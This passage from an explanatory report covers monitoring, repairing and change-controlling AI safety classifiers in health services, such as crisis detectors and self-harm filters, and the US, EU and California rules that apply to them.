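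The service also has to keep its records long enough to review them. Luis and colleagues lost the data on inputs and AI outputs from one of their two trusts because the system deleted them after 30 days. With that setting, a quarterly review could examine only the last month's records.

### From an alarm to a repair

Guan and colleagues describe maintenance as a sequence of detection, analysis and correction. A health service also needs a fallback between detection and analysis, because patients keep writing while staff look for the cause. It should agree on the fallback before launch and name the person who can order it. *Digital infrastructures and data interoperability in radiology for prevention* recommends that monitoring have an owner and "stop rules", which are conditions for taking the AI out of use.

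The right fallback depends on what the classifier does. If a crisis detector may be missing people, staff can read every message. At 10,000 messages a month and 20 seconds each, this takes just under two hours a day. A service with ten times as many messages would need more than 18 hours a day, so it might instead lower the detector's threshold, add a second classifier and give every user a crisis number. If a filter may be letting dangerous answers through, the service can limit the AI to approved leaflets or switch it off. If a filter is blocking ordinary questions, the service can send them to a nurse.

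The fixed set is a good place to start the diagnosis because it separates changes in the classifier from changes in the messages. Clinicians can then label perhaps 200 recent messages, chosen from those that caused the alarm.

| What staff find | Likely cause | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Missing scores or shortened messages | Technical fault | Fix the fault and rescore the affected messages |
| Different verdicts on the fixed set | New model version or setting | Return to the old version if possible, or repeat the local test |
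| Same verdicts on the fixed set, but more errors on new kinds of text | Input shift | Use the new labels to retrain or replace the classifier |
| More or fewer harmful messages, with similar scores to before | Prevalence shift | Correct the scores or reset the threshold, and check staffing |
| Clinicians now disagree with the old labels | Policy shift | Rewrite the policy and relabel the fixed set |

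Policy shift is easy to overlook because the classifier's answers on the fixed set can stay the same after a policy change makes them wrong. Causes can also occur together, such as when a new clinic brings both unfamiliar wording and more urgent messages.

*Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare Administration and Clinical Informatics* lists responses of increasing severity, from reviewing and recalibrating a system to retraining, restricting or withdrawing it. A service can set its own thresholds for these steps. For example, it might start a review when the quarterly audit finds three missed cases, and withdraw the classifier from automatic decisions if the fallback has lasted two weeks without an explanation.

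Before ending the fallback, the service has to test the repair on recent messages. Sandoval and Topcu's procedure records the mix of traffic at the time of the alarm, tests the repair on the same mix, and accepts the repair only if sensitivity and false blocks stay within limits set in advance. Rerunning the case that revealed the fault is worthwhile but gives much weaker evidence that the repair works. Lange and colleagues revised their chatbot's crisis instructions and confirmed that the conversation it had mishandled now triggers the emergency response, but they note that this verifies only the repair of that one failure.

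The service should also search its records for messages that the faulty classifier let through, since some of the people who wrote them may still need help. A repaired classifier may score messages differently, so the monitor needs a new reference period and new alarm limits.

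## Change control and legal duties

A local test measures one combination of classifier, settings, policy and incoming text. Different people control each part, and some of them may not know the classifier exists.

| What changes | Who can change it | Earlier result that may no longer hold |
|---|---|---|
| The classifier | The supplier, or the deployer if it runs a downloaded model | Every error rate, and the choice of threshold |
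| Threshold and filter settings | The deployer | Sensitivity, false-positive rate, staff workload |
| Policy | The deployer's clinicians, or the supplier if the categories are built in | The labels in the test set |
| Forms, templates and record software | Clinic staff and their software suppliers | Error rates on the affected texts |
| The AI model behind an output filter | Its supplier or the deployer | The share of wrong answers that the filter catches |

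Improving one part of a system can invalidate earlier tests of another. Suppose a supplier corrects an overconfident classifier by halving the log-odds of every score. Its scores are now better calibrated, and it ranks messages in the same order. But a hospital that leaves its threshold at 0.80 will stop flagging messages that used to score between 0.80 and 0.94.

The change can also come from outside the AI system. *Identifying and understanding significant change due to drift when assessing AI models* (Rotalinti, Ordish and colleagues, 2026) reports the views of an expert group hosted by Britain's medical device regulator. In one example, involving an AI for breast screening, the share of women recalled for more tests tripled after a software update to the mammography machines, although the AI model was the same. A clinic could cause a similar problem for a text classifier by adding a paragraph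 about suicide prevention to its standard letter.

### Updates from the supplier

A 2025 exchange on Microsoft's support forum suggests that a supplier can change a filter without telling its customers. A developer reported that Azure's self-harm filter had blocked a prompt containing an incident report about 60% of the time. A few weeks later, the same prompt passed consistently with the same settings. Bedhiafi, the volunteer moderator who answered, wrote that Microsoft can adjust the classifiers without changing the API version and doesn't always announce updates.

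A volunteer's reply does not establish Microsoft's policy, still less that of other suppliers. A hospital should therefore ask its own supplier for written answers to these questions before signing a contract:

- Does the classifier have a version number, separate from the customer's settings, and does it appear with every result?
- How much notice do customers get of an update?
- Can a customer stay on the old version while testing the new one, and for how long?

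If the supplier gives no version number, the hospital can look for changes by rerunning borderline messages several times. If the classifier hasn't changed, a message with a 60% chance of being blocked has only about a 1 in 10,000 chance of getting through ten times in a row. A hospital that runs a downloaded model on its own computers avoids surprise updates, but it has to find and install any fixes itself.

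### A record of each change

A change record lets staff connect a later problem to its cause and return to a setup that worked. This invented example is for a crisis detector on a patient portal that receives 1,000 messages a day.

| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Change and reason | Threshold lowered from 0.35 to 0.25 because an audit found missed messages in Spanish |
| Versions | Classifier 4.2, labelling policy 7 |
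| Test set | 400 recent messages, 120 of them harmful, none used to choose the threshold |
| Sensitivity | English: 54 of 60 before, 55 after. Spanish: 42 of 60 before, 51 after |
| False flags | English: 4 of 140 before, 7 after. Spanish: 3 of 140 before, 8 after |
| Expected workload | From about 30 flags a day to about 60 |
| Approver and dates | Clinical safety lead, approved 12 November 2026, live 16 November 2026 |
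| Rollback plan | The on-call engineer restores 0.35 if flags exceed 90 a day for three days |

Without the results for each language, the record would show only that overall sensitivity rose from 80% to 88%. The approver could not see that Spanish speakers gained most of the benefit or that they are still less protected than English speakers.

Rollback is harder with a hosted classifier, because the supplier may have withdrawn the old version. The plan has to name a fallback for that case, such as having staff read every message. If the supplier gives no version number, the record should include the classifier's scores on the fixed set of labelled messages, so that staff can later check whether the classifier has changed.

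### Full retests and short ones

A full retest repeats the local test on fresh messages and is worth doing when a change could affect most scores or most labels. A short retest reruns the fixed set and adds some labelled examples of whatever has changed.

| Full retest | Short retest |
|---|---|
| New or retrained classifier | Threshold moved within the range already tested |
| New supplier | New form or template |
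| Policy rewritten for a whole category | One rule clarified, with the affected messages relabelled |
| New language, patient group or type of clinic | Update to record or transcription software |
| New use of a flag, such as blocking messages instead of ranking them | Change to who receives the flags |
| New AI model behind an output filter | New AI model behind an input filter |

The last row differs because an input filter reads what patients write, and a new AI model does not immediately change that. An output filter checks the new model's answers, and Kaumenova and colleagues found that it may catch a much smaller share of one model's errors than of another's.

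A short retest is more likely to catch large faults than small ones. Suppose the fixed set contains 50 harmful messages and a change makes the classifier miss an extra 5% of such messages. The chance that the set shows no new miss is $0.95^{50}$, or about 8%. If the change makes the classifier miss an extra 2%, the chance is about 36%. If a short retest gives an unexpected result, a full one should follow.

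Staff should compare each result with both the previous version's result and the last full test. Otherwise, ten changes that each lower sensitivity by one percentage point could all pass as harmless, even though together they reduce it from 90% to 80%.

### Where the law applies to guardrails

As of December 2026, none of these three sets of rules covers every health guardrail.

| Rules | Apply to the guardrail itself | Apply to it as part of something larger | Do not apply |
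|---|---|---|---|
| US change plans for device software | If the guardrail is a medical device | If it is part of an AI-enabled device | General filters outside any device |
| EU duties for high-risk AI | Probably, if it sorts contacts with emergency services | If it is a safety component of a medical device that needs outside assessment | Most other filters |
| California's SB 243 | No | If a companion chatbot's operator relies on it | Guardrails on other chatbots |

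In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software as a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent disease, with some exceptions. A general filter on a hospital's appointment chatbot would normally fall outside this definition. If an AI therapy product is a device, a crisis classifier inside it would be part of that device. A detector sold to help clinicians assess suicide risk could be a device itself.

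The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) explains how the maker of an AI-enabled device can get future changes approved in advance. The plan has three parts: the planned changes, the method for developing, testing and introducing them, and an assessment of their effects. For instance, a maker might plan to retrain its crisis classifier twice a year, set a minimum sensitivity for each language, and assess the risk of extra false flags. The FDA reviews the plan with the application to sell the device. The maker can then make the planned changes without a new application for each one.

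These are recommendations for manufacturers, and they don't permit a hospital to alter a device it has bought. They may also change for chatbots. In August, the FDA (2026) published a discussion paper on devices that use generative AI and asked for comments on subjects including monitoring after sale. The paper creates no duties. According to RAPS's *GenAI*, a report from a society of regulatory professionals, the FDA received more than 500 comments, which gave conflicting advice. Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reports that AI guidance is among the agency's priorities for the 2027 fiscal year.

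Guardrails that hospitals build themselves are another difficulty. RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models* describes a proposal by Scott Gottlieb, a former head of the FDA, for Congress to write separate rules for AI that academic medical centres develop and use. Gottlieb argues that these systems should be neither regulated as commercial devices nor left unregulated.

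**European Union.** The EU's AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk AI system, usually the company that develops it, to monitor the system after sale under a written plan. This duty does not yet apply in practice because *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since July, postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for uses listed in the Act's Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for products such as medical devices. Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, gives the same dates for serious-incident reporting and deployers' duties. The European Commission must publish guidance on monitoring plans, with a voluntary template, by 2 September 2027.

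Annex III includes AI that sorts emergency calls or patients by urgency. In its draft examples, the European Commission classes a chatbot that assesses the urgency of contacts with emergency mental health services as high-risk. It does the same for software that alerts a call-taker to a life-threatening call in the queue, even though a person makes the decision. A crisis line's detector would therefore probably be covered even if it only reordered the queue. Software that transcribes calls and picks out keywords without classifying the calls would not be covered. Coverage is less certain for a detector on an ordinary patient portal, because the portal is not an emergency service.

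A guardrail can also be high-risk if it is a safety component of a medical device that needs assessment by an outside body. The July regulation defines a safety component as a component meant to prevent or reduce risks to health and safety, or one whose failure endangers people or property. A filter that stops a medical device from giving dangerous doses fits this definition well. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), written before the regulation, count false negatives and drift as possible failures. They also state that an add-on or remote service can qualify, so buying the filter separately would not automatically exempt it.

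In May 2026, lawmakers rejected a proposal to exempt medical devices from most of the Act, according to Gleiss Lutz's *Healthcare and Life Sciences*, a law firm's guide. The Commission can still limit some duties where device law gives equal protection, but it cannot limit the monitoring duty. A separate revision of device law is pending, and the Council of the EU reports that the European Parliament aims to vote on its position in early 2027.

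The July regulation already lets providers and deployers use sensitive personal data, such as ethnicity, to test for bias that could affect people's health. They may do so only if it is strictly necessary and other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not work. They must also protect the data, keep it from other parties and delete it afterwards. A hospital could use such data to check a guardrail's error rates for an ethnic minority, but the regulation does not require it to.

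California's SB 243 has regulated companion chatbots since 1 January 2026. Skadden's *New California ‘Companion Chatbot’ Law Imposes Disclosure, Safety Protocol and Annual Reporting* (2025) describes these chatbots as AI systems designed for adaptive, human-like social interaction. According to the California Legislature's analysis of the bill, an operator must have a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts, including referral to a crisis service, before its chatbot may engage with anyone. The duties fall on the operator, not the maker of the classifier that detects those thoughts.

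The law firm Bass, Berry & Sims warns that the law may cover some chatbots not designed purely for social interaction, which could include those used by health services. The firm also notes that individuals can sue. A chatbot that checks on lonely patients every day is more likely to be covered than one that books blood tests.

The California Legislature's *CA SB243* requires operators to use "evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal ideation". The Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* notes that the law defines neither "evidence-based" nor "suicidal ideation", so an operator can't be sure that a particular classifier complies. A written definition and a local test would at least give the operator evidence to defend its choice.

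From 1 July 2027, operators must report each year how many crisis referrals their chatbots issued in the previous calendar year, and describe their protocols. The first report will cover 2026, so an operator that deletes its logs after 30 days needs to save the counts separately. Reports go to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention, according to the law firm Epstein Becker Green, and the office will publish data from them.

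The law limits the reports to these items, which do not include error rates. Like a flag rate, a count of referrals does not measure how many people the detector missed. An earlier version of the bill required third-party audits, which might have examined such questions, but legislators replaced them with self-reporting.

### How strict approval should be

Strict approval protects patients because a fix for one problem can cause another. For example, Sandoval and Topcu's retraining of Llama Guard led to too many false blocks. Approval also gives someone a chance to ask about patient groups that the engineers did not test.

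But patients are also at risk while a fix awaits approval. If a detector has started to miss 30 more messages a month, as in the earlier monitoring example, then during a six-week approval process it will miss about 45 messages that a fully repaired detector would have caught.

In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce warns more broadly that a poorly designed framework, whether too strict or too loose, could delay patients' access to useful tools and discourage investment. The Chamber represents device makers and AI developers, who have an interest in lighter rules, so its warning needs support from data on approval times.

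The EU's transitional rules could discourage providers from repairing their classifiers. A high-risk system already on the market when the requirements take effect is exempt until its provider significantly changes its design. The provider must then meet all the requirements, including a conformity assessment. A provider could therefore save money by leaving an ageing classifier alone, even if retraining would make it safer. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed.

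A hospital can use a similar pre-approved plan to reduce delays in its own procedures. Its safety committee might allow staff to set a crisis detector's threshold between 0.20 and 0.35, provided that a short retest shows no loss of sensitivity in any language and nurses have time to read the extra flagged messages. Staff could then lower the threshold on the day they discover missed messages. Raising it would usually reduce sensitivity, so the committee would have to approve that change.

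Neither loosening nor tightening a filter that blocks messages or answers is safe by default. An emergency change could instead send the disputed cases to a nurse. The change should expire after a fixed period, perhaps two weeks, unless the committee has reviewed the test results and approved it.
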